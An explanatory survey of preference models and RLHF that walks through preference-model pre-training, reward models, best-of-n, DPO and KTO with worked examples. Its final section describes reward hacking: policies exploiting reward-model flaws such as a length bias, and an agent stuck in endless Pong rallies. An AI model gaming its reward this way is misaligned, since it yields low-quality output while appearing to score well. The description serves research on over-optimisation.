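As long as a₀ + a₁ is less than 1, every pass gets a higher reward than every failure. The main experiments set a₀ to 0.15 and a₁ to 0, which ranks only the failures. With these settings, Moon answers A and B would each get a reward of 1, C would get 0.15 and D would get −0.15. The comparisons are never used to decide whether an answer is acceptable, so it doesn't matter that they have no zero point.

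On the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the method raised the success rate of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400 training steps. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 34.4% to 35.5% after 270 steps. Random extra rewards of the same size did not produce the same gains, so the content of the comparisons mattered. The larger model's gain of 1.1 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation between evaluation runs, which was 1.7 points for the pass/fail baseline.

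## Pre-training preference models on public data

Ratings and comparisons take people's time, which developers usually have to pay for. The largest set of human judgements in the 2021 study had 64,000 training pairs, and a developer with a new purpose may have only a few hundred. Public websites, however, hold millions of judgements, such as votes on answers, that people made for their own reasons. Askell and colleagues used these in an extra training stage called preference model pre-training. Their models first learned to predict text, then learned from the public judgements, and were finally fine-tuned on the small dataset for the task.

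### Turning votes and edits into pairs

The public judgements came from three websites.

| Source | Better text | Worse text | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | answer with the higher score | another answer to the same question | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | comment with more upvotes | another comment at the same point in a discussion | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | section after an editor undid suspected vandalism | the same section before the repair | 1.4 million |

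For Stack Exchange, Askell and colleagues scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the questioner had accepted it. Answers with negative votes scored −1. An answer with 11 upvotes scores 4 and one with 8 scores 3, so they can form a pair. If the questioner accepted the answer with 8 upvotes, both score 4 and the pair shows no preference. The logarithm makes the step from 0 to 1 upvote count as much as the step from 31 to 63. The pairwise loss uses only which answer scores higher, not by how much.

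Askell and colleagues used Reddit data only from communities they judged to be high quality. They left out one where users pass moral judgement on each other because it overlapped with the Commonsense Morality task.

They then fine-tuned on seven of their nine tasks, all except Code Correctness and Lambada. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pre-training on the public data made models with more than about a billion parameters significantly more accurate, but it didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, though less. The tasks often had little in common with the public data, so the models must have learned something fairly general about which texts people prefer.

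### Binarisation

Before using the pairs, Askell and colleagues converted them with a procedure they call binarisation. It turns the comparison "A is better than B" into two new comparisons:

- GOOD:A is better than BAD:A
- BAD:B is better than GOOD:B

As in the binary Ethics tasks, each new pair contains the same text with both labels, so the model has to judge A and B separately. The converted dataset has twice as many pairs as the original.

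The pairwise loss then turns into a familiar one. Let s(A) be the score of GOOD:A minus the score of BAD:A, and define s(B) in the same way. The two losses are

log(1 + e^(−s(A))) and log(1 + e^(s(B))).

These are the binary cross-entropy losses for a classifier with logit s, when A is labelled 1 and B is labelled 0. Binarisation therefore trains the kind of winner-or-loser classifier that Sun and colleagues recommended three years later as an alternative to Bradley–Terry.

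Askell and colleagues also pre-trained on the original, ranked pairs, but the binarised pairs gave higher accuracy after fine-tuning, by 5 percentage points on average with 500 fine-tuning pairs and by 2 points with 5,000. The results varied a lot between tasks. One would expect ranked pairs to work better, since preference models are meant to learn a ranking, and the results surprised some of the team.

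### Unscrambling a learned ranking

Askell and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned one ranking may have to unlearn it before learning another. Suppose Stack Exchange voters prefer the most technical explanation of the Moon's phases, while annotators for a children's encyclopedia prefer the simplest. A model pre-trained on the votes starts out ranking the answers in the wrong order for the encyclopedia, and it takes some of the fine-tuning data to reverse that ranking.

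In their account, binary pre-training leads to a less rigid score. The formula for s(A) suggests why. Adding the same amount to the scores of GOOD:A and BAD:A leaves s(A) unchanged, so the loss does not determine how high text A scores overall compared with text B. The network learns features that distinguish good texts from bad ones, but it does not learn a fixed order of unlabelled texts that later training would have to undo.

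They tested the idea on artificial data. They put all 676 two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ in a random order and repeated each one to make a short text. The fine-tuning task was to learn this order from pairs. Four of the pre-training datasets used copies of the order altered by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps of two combinations. A fifth dataset labelled the top half of the original order good and the bottom half bad.

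We can estimate how much of the original order each dataset preserved. The probability that a given symbol never moved during k swaps is (1 − 2/676)^k. If we treat every other symbol as having moved to a random position, we can use this probability to estimate the share of pairs still in the right order.

| Pre-training data | Pairs in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order | Pairs with no order |
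|---|---|---|---|
| 10 swaps | 98% | 2% | – |
| 40 swaps | 93% | 7% | – |
| 160 swaps | 77% | 23% | – |
| 640 swaps | 55% | 45% | – |
| Good and bad halves | 50% | – | 50% |

The more swaps there were, the more fine-tuning data the model needed, and beyond a certain amount of scrambling it did worse than a model with no preference pre-training. Pre-training on the good and bad halves worked about as well as pre-training on the 40-swap data. This supports the hypothesis more strongly than it may seem to, because a model that could only separate the halves and guessed the order within each would get 75% of pairs right, which is closer to the 160-swap data. Yet the model trained on the halves learned the full order about as efficiently as one that started with 93%, which suggests that a missing order does less harm than a wrong one.

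The symbol experiment, however, split the ranking once through the middle, which removes the order within each half. In the real procedure, binarised labels can still preserve the whole order, because better answers win more often. The experiment shows that coarse labels can transfer better than a badly wrong ranking, but not that this is why binarised forum votes transferred better than ranked ones. Binarisation also doubles the number of training steps in one pass through the data, which may have contributed.

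The advantage of binary pre-training is consistent with the advantage of ranked data in the earlier comparison with imitation, because the two stages have different purposes. Fine-tuning data contains the ranking the developer wants, so learning it in detail is useful. The ranking in pre-training data comes from other people with another purpose, and details that don't carry over interfere with fine-tuning. If the public ranking were very close to the final one, the symbol experiment suggests that ranked pre-training would work better, since 10 swaps worked better than the two halves.

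### The pairwise loss needed help from imitation

Askell and colleagues found that preference pre-training worked well only when they combined two losses:

total loss = λ × pairwise loss + μ × imitation loss on the better text.

They set both weights to 1. Unlike in their imitation fine-tuning, they didn't mask the prompt, so the model learned to predict the question as well as the better answer.

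To see what each loss contributed, they varied the weights of the two losses when pre-training on Reddit, then fine-tuned on summaries and HellaSwag. Pre-training with the pairwise loss alone helped when there was very little fine-tuning data, but with more data the model did worse than one without this pre-training. The imitation loss alone made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because it only continues ordinary language-model training. Using both losses consistently beat using either one alone or skipping this stage. Results with the other sources and tasks were similar.

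They hypothesize that the pairwise loss alone encourages the model to learn trivial features such as the length of a text or the frequency of certain tokens. If longer comments tend to get more upvotes, a model can lower its pairwise loss by measuring length, which may be useless for the next task. Predicting a good comment word by word requires knowledge of its content. They didn't test which features the models had learned, so the results could also mean that training on pairs alone makes a network lose some of its general knowledge of language, and that the imitation loss prevents this. Cobbe's mathematics verifiers also improved when they were trained to predict text as well as correctness.

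### Pairs without votes

Askell and colleagues also made a version of the Reddit dataset with machine-written comments as the worse examples. They fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to imitate the better comments, which people had written, and replaced each worse comment with one of the model's samples. These pairs helped on HellaSwag, which has machine-written endings, and transferred somewhat better to the summary task, which also contains machine-written text. Results were mixed on the Ethics tasks, which contain none. The method can produce free comparisons from any collection of good writing, even if nobody has voted on it.

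A newer method also uses human-written text for its worse responses. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), Fan and colleagues trained a preference model on unlabelled web text. The real continuation of a passage served as the better response, and continuations from elsewhere in the same training batch served as the worse ones. A model can't distinguish them by spotting machine-written text, but it may do so by spotting a change of subject. Such pairs directly teach it that D, the Moon answer about tides, is off the point, but are less likely to teach it that C, which confuses phases with eclipses, is wrong.

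### WorldPM

The 2021 study showed that public data helps, but did not examine how the benefit grows with the amount of data. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

They chose the source by training a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. The Stack Exchange model did best on all five benchmarks. On RewardBench, it scored 84.4%, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for the question-and-answer site Quora. A model trained only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored 83.3%, even though RewardBench also covers chat and safety. This suggests that much of what models learn from the votes does not depend on the subject.

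Each training pair in WorldPM consists of two different answers with different numbers of votes, scored with the ordinary pairwise loss. Askell and colleagues would call this ranked data, although Wang and colleagues describe their method as consistent with the binary approach of 2021. WorldPM therefore shows how ranked pre-training scales, but does not settle whether binarisation would have done better.

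They tested the models on 12 sets of answer pairs in three groups. In the adversarial tests, the worse answer looks good but contains a planted error, goes off topic or leaves something out. In the objective tests, one answer is verifiably correct. In the subjective tests, people or GPT-4 chose the better answer. The table shows whether the test loss kept falling as the pre-training data grew.

| Tests | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
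|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | yes | yes | yes |
| Objective | no | weakly, on two of six | yes, on all six |
| Subjective | no | no | no |

Where the loss fell, it roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the data lowered it by about the same proportion. On some of the harder objective tests, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse with more data.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective tests reward style. People and AI judges often prefer long answers with headings and lists, while the pre-trained models relied on these features less as training went on. To test this, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the judges' choices from the model's scores and from differences in length and formatting. After this adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-judged tests. But more training data still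 brought no improvement, so style explains only part of the result, and they leave the rest as an open question.

Alternatively, Stack Exchange voters and the test judges may want different things. Someone voting on programming answers may value precision, while a chatbot user may value a friendly tone. In that case, more votes would give a more exact estimate of the wrong preference. Wang and colleagues consider such conflicts likely, but they measured only those over length and formatting.

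The WorldPM experiments also provide some evidence about the trivial features that Askell and colleagues suspected. The researchers divided held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer was better but on only 57% of the others, as one would expect if it relied heavily on length. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and rose steadily on the second. So the pairwise loss does favour a shortcut at first, but a model can get past it with enough data. This may be why WorldPM succeeded without an imitation loss, but it also had stronger base models and cleaner data than the 2021 experiments on Reddit, and nobody has separated these causes.

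Wang and colleagues tested whether the stage helps with later fine-tuning by fine-tuning on three preference datasets of very different sizes, starting from either the ordinary language model or WorldPM. These are the style-adjusted accuracies for the 72-billion-parameter model.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices between chatbots | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
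| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Planted flaws (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The gains are largest with the smallest dataset, which agrees with the 2021 finding, and on mathematics and code. Safety does not improve consistently. Wang and colleagues state improvements as relative percentages, so they report the gain on code with 7,000 pairs as 14%, which is 8.5 percentage points. The starting point matters less once a developer has hundreds of thousands of good comparisons, although mathematics still improved by almost four points.

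### POLAR

A ranking from public votes may conflict with the one a developer wants, so another option is to pre-train on a task without rankings. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise whether two responses came from the same policy, a method they call policy discriminative learning (POLAR).

Their motivation comes from reinforcement learning. The usual method rewards a policy for good responses and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under such a reward satisfies

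reward = β log [P_best(response) / P_initial(response)] + a constant for the prompt,

where β is the strength of the penalty. A reward thus describes how the desired policy differs from the initial one. Dou and colleagues reason that a model which has learned to measure differences between policies in general should need little further training to measure the difference that matters for a particular task.

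To make a training example, they took the opening of a text from a pretraining corpus and picked two language models at random. The first model continued the text twice, giving A₁ and A₂, and the second continued it once, giving B. Unlike an ordinary preference model, POLAR reads two responses, a reference and a candidate, and scores how well the candidate matches the reference. The pre-training loss is the pairwise one:

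loss = log(1 + exp(r(A₁, B) − r(A₁, A₂))).

The loss is low when A₂ matches A₁ better than B does. The continuations came from 184 policies, 78 of which were successive checkpoints of a single model. They totalled 3.6 trillion tokens, compared with about 30 billion in WorldPM's 15 million pairs. Dou and colleagues trained POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. Training the larger one took 175 hours on 912 graphics processors, not including the computation used to generate the text.

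The model learns from human preferences only in fine-tuning, which used 150,000 prompts with three ranked responses each. The best response serves as the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst. If three answers about the Moon were ranked A, B, C from best to worst, the model would read A and learn that B matches it better than C.

On tests of the same form, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model chose correctly on 81.0% of science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best existing preference model, and on 85.5% of creative writing prompts, compared with 57.9%. Across all categories, it beat a fine-tuned WorldPM model with 72 billion parameters by an average of 5.8 percentage points. But POLAR was trained to use a reference answer and the other models were not. Dou and colleagues tried adding the reference to the other models' prompts and reported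 whichever result was better. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make up for the missing training.

In POLAR's control experiment, models with the same fine-tuning and references but no POLAR pre-training were also competitive on the preference tests. The benefit of pre-training appeared when the models supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score of an 8-billion-parameter assistant on 20 benchmarks after reinforcement learning, compared with 56.5 before it.

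| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and references | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| References only | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Neither | 57.6 | 59.7 |

Pre-training added about three points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger, while references added one to two points. The 7-billion-parameter model with references but no pre-training slightly outperformed the WorldPM model, which led to a score of 60.5. Fine-tuning the assistant to imitate the reference answers directly left it at 56.4, so the improvement didn't come simply from access to good answers.

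POLAR's loss also fell predictably as models grew from 50 million to a billion parameters. It was proportional to N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large had a loss about 9% lower. This loss measures how well a model tells policies apart, which may not predict how well it judges quality. Two language models can differ in the phrases they use most or how often they use lists while being equally helpful, so pre-training may teach the kind of superficial features that worried Askell and colleagues. The results in reinforcement learning suggest that it also teaches something more useful.

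The method needs a good reference answer for every training prompt, which limits where it applies. A correct answer that takes a different approach may also score badly because it doesn't resemble the reference. Dou and colleagues report early signs that an answer to a different prompt with similar reasoning can also serve as a reference, which would make references easier to supply.

### Learning from chatbot users

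Chatbot users also react to the answers they get, and these reactions are more relevant to training an assistant than forum votes. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained preference models on reactions in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, without annotated pairs. They used a language model to rate how satisfied each user was with an answer, based on the user's next message. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% showed no clear sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers found more positive cases among follow-up questions that showed interest, discarded the unclear cases, and kept 186,000 answers rated from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

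Since each answer has its own label, they used a pointwise loss. The model estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and each estimate is trained with binary cross-entropy. The score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional preference models. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, below seven of those eight models. It started from the newer Qwen3 model, so the better results may not all be due to the data. For the same amount of data, training on reactions from ten times as many users consistently gave better results.

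Labels based on user reactions are also systematically wrong for some refusals, because people often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 of these labels, about 0.3% of the data. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on cases where refusing is correct, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on cases where answering is correct.

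## From a learned score to a trained assistant

A preference model's score improves an assistant's answers only when developers use it to choose among responses or to train the model that writes them. This is true whether the preference model learned from annotators, forum votes or the reactions of chatbot users.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n responses. Suppose a policy answers the Moon question with A 10% of the time, B 20%, C 40% and D 30%, and the preference model scores these answers 2, 1, 0 and −1. With four samples, the chance of getting at least one A is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. The system returns the irrelevant answer D only if all four samples are D, which happens less than 1% of the time. The policy hasn't changed, so the system must generate and score four answers for every question.

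Reinforcement learning moves most of this cost into training. It repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. The preference model, now called a reward model, scores the response.
3. The training program compares the score with the score it expected for that prompt. It makes the response more likely if the score was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower.

Step 3 makes the same change that imitation would make for that response, multiplied by the actual score minus the expected score. This difference can be negative, so the policy learns from bad responses as well as good ones.

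Maximising the score alone would be risky, because the policy could drift into text unlike anything the reward model learned from. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty. With r(x, y) as the score of response y to prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [P_policy(y | x) / P_start(y | x)].

P_start is the model before reinforcement learning, usually an imitation-trained one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *REBEL* (2024) uses β = 0.05 for training models to summarise Reddit posts. Suppose one summary scores 3.0, and training has raised its log-probability from −60 to −40. The penalty is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which leaves R = 2. Another summary scores 2.5, and its log-probability has risen from −55 to −50. Its penalty is 0.25, so its R is 2.25, higher than the first summary's despite the lower score.

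The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to produce only one kind of response, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

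We can work out which policy is best under this objective. For a fixed prompt, define

P*(y) = P_start(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of P_start(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log [P*(y) / P_start(y)] + β log Z. If we substitute this into R and average over the responses of any policy P, we get

average R = β log Z − β × KL divergence of P from P*.

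The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when P = P*, so P* is the best policy. The table shows P* for the Moon answers at two penalty strengths, with best-of-4 for comparison.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 42% | 23% | 1% | 1.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 41% | 30% | 22% | 6% | 1.07 |
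| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 | 74% | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.67 |

At β = 0.05, one extra point of score multiplies a response's probability by e^20, or about 485 million. Spread over a 50-token summary, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

If we add the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt, the change in Z cancels it and P* stays the same. So it does no harm here that scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point.

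### Comparing clips of robots and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Annotators watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called them equal, or skipped the pair. As in the later T-REX, a network learned to score each moment by training with the pairwise loss. Meanwhile, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the agent on the predicted rewards, with no imitation stage, and annotators compared new clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

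Christiano and colleagues also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of a choice then lies between 5% and 95%, so one careless answer about an obvious pair adds at most −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0 to the loss.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, although they never saw the true reward. The robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, annotators favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score.

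The study also tested whether comparisons are better training data than numerical scores. A simulated annotator supplied either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, learning to predict comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

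### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

Stiennon's team at OpenAI applied the method to text. They collected about 123,000 Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, and fine-tuned language models to imitate those summaries. These models wrote candidate summaries for annotators to compare, and were the starting point for both the reward model and the policy. Annotators made nearly 65,000 comparisons. The team then trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

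Stiennon and colleagues measured quality by how often people preferred a model's summary to the original author's. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of the time, while an imitation model ten times as large won 43%. A perfect imitator that sampled from what it had learned would win about half the time, because its summaries would be just like the originals. The policy's 61% is therefore evidence that a learned score can take a model beyond its demonstrations, as it did for Brown's Atari players.

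Part of the gain came from the policies learning to write longer summaries. For the policy with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods. After adjustment for length, people still preferred that policy's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time.

The experiment also favoured ranking in the data it used. The imitation models copied what Reddit users had written, whereas the comparisons came from trained, closely supervised annotators who worked for thousands of hours. The team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of data works better for the same money.

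The experiment also tested whether log-probability could predict which of two summaries people would prefer. When both summaries came from policies trained on human feedback, the imitation model's log-probabilities agreed with people's choices no more than half the time, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. A larger imitation model wasn't reliably better. This fits the 2021 result on ranked tasks, where discriminators clearly outperformed log-probability.

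*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces this work with the openly available Pythia models, which later researchers used to study why the method works.

### Imitation first, then ranking

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same three stages to train GPT-3 to follow general instructions, producing the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

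| Stage | Prompts | Human evidence | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13,000 | demonstrations | imitation loss |
| Reward modelling | 33,000 | rankings of 4 to 9 responses | pairwise loss |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | none | score minus penalty |

Demonstrations show the model what kind of text to write, rankings train the reward model, and reinforcement learning needs only prompts. The imitation-trained model supplies most of the responses for ranking, the starting weights for the reward model, and the reference point for the penalty. A poor imitation stage would therefore affect the later stages.

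A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, with each response in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from a ranking as one example. The reward model then processes each response only once, which also saves computation.

The imitation loss was a poor guide to quality. After one pass through the demonstrations, the supervised models began to get worse at predicting unseen ones, but with more passes, up to 16, they wrote responses that both the reward model and people rated more highly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore used the reward model to choose which supervised model to keep.

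Reinforcement learning lowered performance on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To reduce these losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a reward for predicting ordinary pretraining text:

average of [r − β log (P_policy / P_start)] + γ × average log P_policy(pretraining text),

where γ sets the weight of the added term. This is again an imitation objective, now used to preserve old skills. It greatly reduced the losses without making annotators like the responses less. Askell and colleagues had combined the two losses in a similar way when pre-training preference models.

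Annotators preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. The 73% figure better measures what rankings and reinforcement learning add to imitation, although the full pipeline also used more human data. Annotators even preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

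These preferences came from a small group of people, so Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose data was left out of training. Accuracy was 69.6% for these annotators and 72.4% for those in the training group. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which annotators agreed with one another.

After its 2021 comparison, Anthropic trained an assistant by reinforcement learning on preference models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. This is expected for small changes, because if every probability moves by an amount proportional to δ, the average score changes in proportion to δ and the divergence in proportion to δ². The Moon example behaves similarly. At β = 1 and β = 0.5 the score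 gains are 0.97 and 1.57, and the square roots of the divergence are 0.69 and 1.16, so the ratio is about 1.4 both times. Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the divergence. The paper suggests that a departure from this relation might help reveal unexpected behaviour during training.

### Skipping the reward model

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. For any policy P, the score

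r(y) = β log [P(y) / P_start(y)] + β log Z

makes P the best policy, so every policy has an implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Hosseini's team used to train a verifier, puts this reward into the pairwise loss. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels. If we write ℓ for log [P(y) / P_start(y)], the loss is

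loss = log(1 + exp(β(ℓ_bad − ℓ_good))).

The trainer can minimise this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has moved the log-probability of the better response from −50 to −47 and that of the worse one from −45 to −49. Then ℓ is 3 for the better response and −4 for the worse. The implicit rewards differ by 0.7, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40.

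The loss would be just as low if the better response had fallen by 2 and the worse one by 9. DPO can therefore make a good response less likely, as long as the bad one falls by more, whereas the imitation loss always makes the good example more likely. The probability that both responses lose under DPO goes to responses that nobody has judged.

DPO needs pairs. *InstructionCP* (2024) also describes Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method by Ethayarajh and colleagues that needs to know only whether each output is desirable. In its simplest form, the loss is

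1 − σ(β(ℓ − z)) for a desirable response, and 1 − σ(β(z − ℓ)) for an undesirable one.

Here σ is the sigmoid function and z is an estimate of the policy's average drift from its starting point. The loss falls when the log-ratio of a desirable response rises above z, or when that of an undesirable response drops below z.

KTO suits data such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, where each prompt may have only one response. It can also learn from a prompt whose four sampled solutions are all correct, which gives DPO no pairs to train on. But like any method that uses only pass/fail labels, KTO cannot learn that Moon answer A is better than B. When a prompt has both passes and failures, a trainer can use either KTO or DPO.

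### Why does the longer route work better?

Training a reward model on comparisons and then running reinforcement learning against it usually works better in practice than training the policy directly on the comparisons. This is surprising because the reward model can't add any information about what people prefer that isn't already in the comparisons. Sampling new responses doesn't add any either, because the same reward model labels them. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same set of scores and training finds the exact optimum at each stage.

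They reproduced the gap in a controlled experiment in which Pythia models summarized Reddit posts and the language model GPT-4o judged the summaries. Both routes started from the same imitation-trained model and used the same human comparisons. Both also updated the policy with DPO, so the algorithm couldn't explain any difference. The direct route ran DPO on the human comparisons. The longer route first trained a reward model on those comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst.

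The longer route did better by 10 to 12 percentage points across the amounts of human data tested. It could also improve a policy already trained with DPO, using only the same human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations and found each insufficient.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| It helps to learn from the policy's own responses | The labels on those responses contain no new human judgements |
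| Direct fitting fails to keep the policy near its starting point | The gap remained when both routes used the same penalty |
| Direct fitting is a harder optimisation problem | Both routes used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the prompts for the longer route barely helped |
| Reward models can make use of more varied data | The longer route still improved a DPO policy when all the training responses came from one model |
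| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained |

Their explanation is that judging is easier to learn than producing. To judge routes through a maze, for example, a model only has to learn that good ones reach the exit without going through a wall, and a few examples may be enough. To produce a route, it must learn which way to turn at every junction. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that satisfies the rule, which takes computation but no more human judgements. Direct fitting has to learn the whole policy from the comparisons, and the policies it must choose from include many that no simple rule would recommend.

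Judging summaries seemed to be simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this first by cutting the summaries to two words, which left little to plan, and the longer route gained only about one percentage point. They then replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how much a summary overlaps with a particular human-written one, and the longer route gained nothing. To judge by this measure, a model needs to know the human summary, and a model that knows it can write it down.

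The result for two-word summaries could simply reflect how little room such short texts leave for any method to improve. The ROUGE-L test is more convincing because a second pass of direct training still raised the score slightly, so there was room for improvement. However, all the experiments concern summaries, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that their explanation has held up in more tests than the alternatives.

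If this is right, DPO is enough when the desired response is easy to work out from the standard for judging it, or when there is enough data to determine the whole policy. Learning a score first and then training the policy on it should help most with long tasks that are easier to check than to do. The same should apply to KTO, which also fits a policy directly to fixed data, but these experiments did not include it.

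### Over-optimisation

The harder a system searches for a high score, the more it favours responses that the scoring model overrates, as happened with Cobbe's verifier and Askell's code rankers. In reinforcement learning this leads to reward hacking, which *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes as a drift into unnatural or low-quality text that earns a high score.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from the original model than best-of-n sampling can. Keeping the best of n samples gives a KL divergence from the original model of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for 64 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. One of Stiennon's experimental policies reached 250.

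That policy belonged to a series trained on an early reward model with penalties of different strengths. Annotators compared each policy's summaries with the originals. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but more optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. At the strongest optimisation, people tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores. ROUGE, the overlap measure, was an even worse target than the learned reward models, and quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when it was used for best-of-n selection.

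The final reward models also favoured longer summaries, a bias that a policy could exploit by writing more. Annotators made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it above the original only 62.6% of the time.

In Pong, Christiano and colleagues found that when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same sequence of moves in endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. New comparisons can correct the reward model where the policy has begun to exploit it.

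In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how over-optimisation grows. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores for the policies rose and then fell. The gain in these scores followed d(a − bd) for best-of-n and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial policies, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model.

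Near d = 0 the best-of-n curve is almost a straight line, which agrees with the square-root relation in Anthropic's experiments. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, or a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 samples. With 22,000 samples, d is about 3 and the gain has dropped to 0.75.

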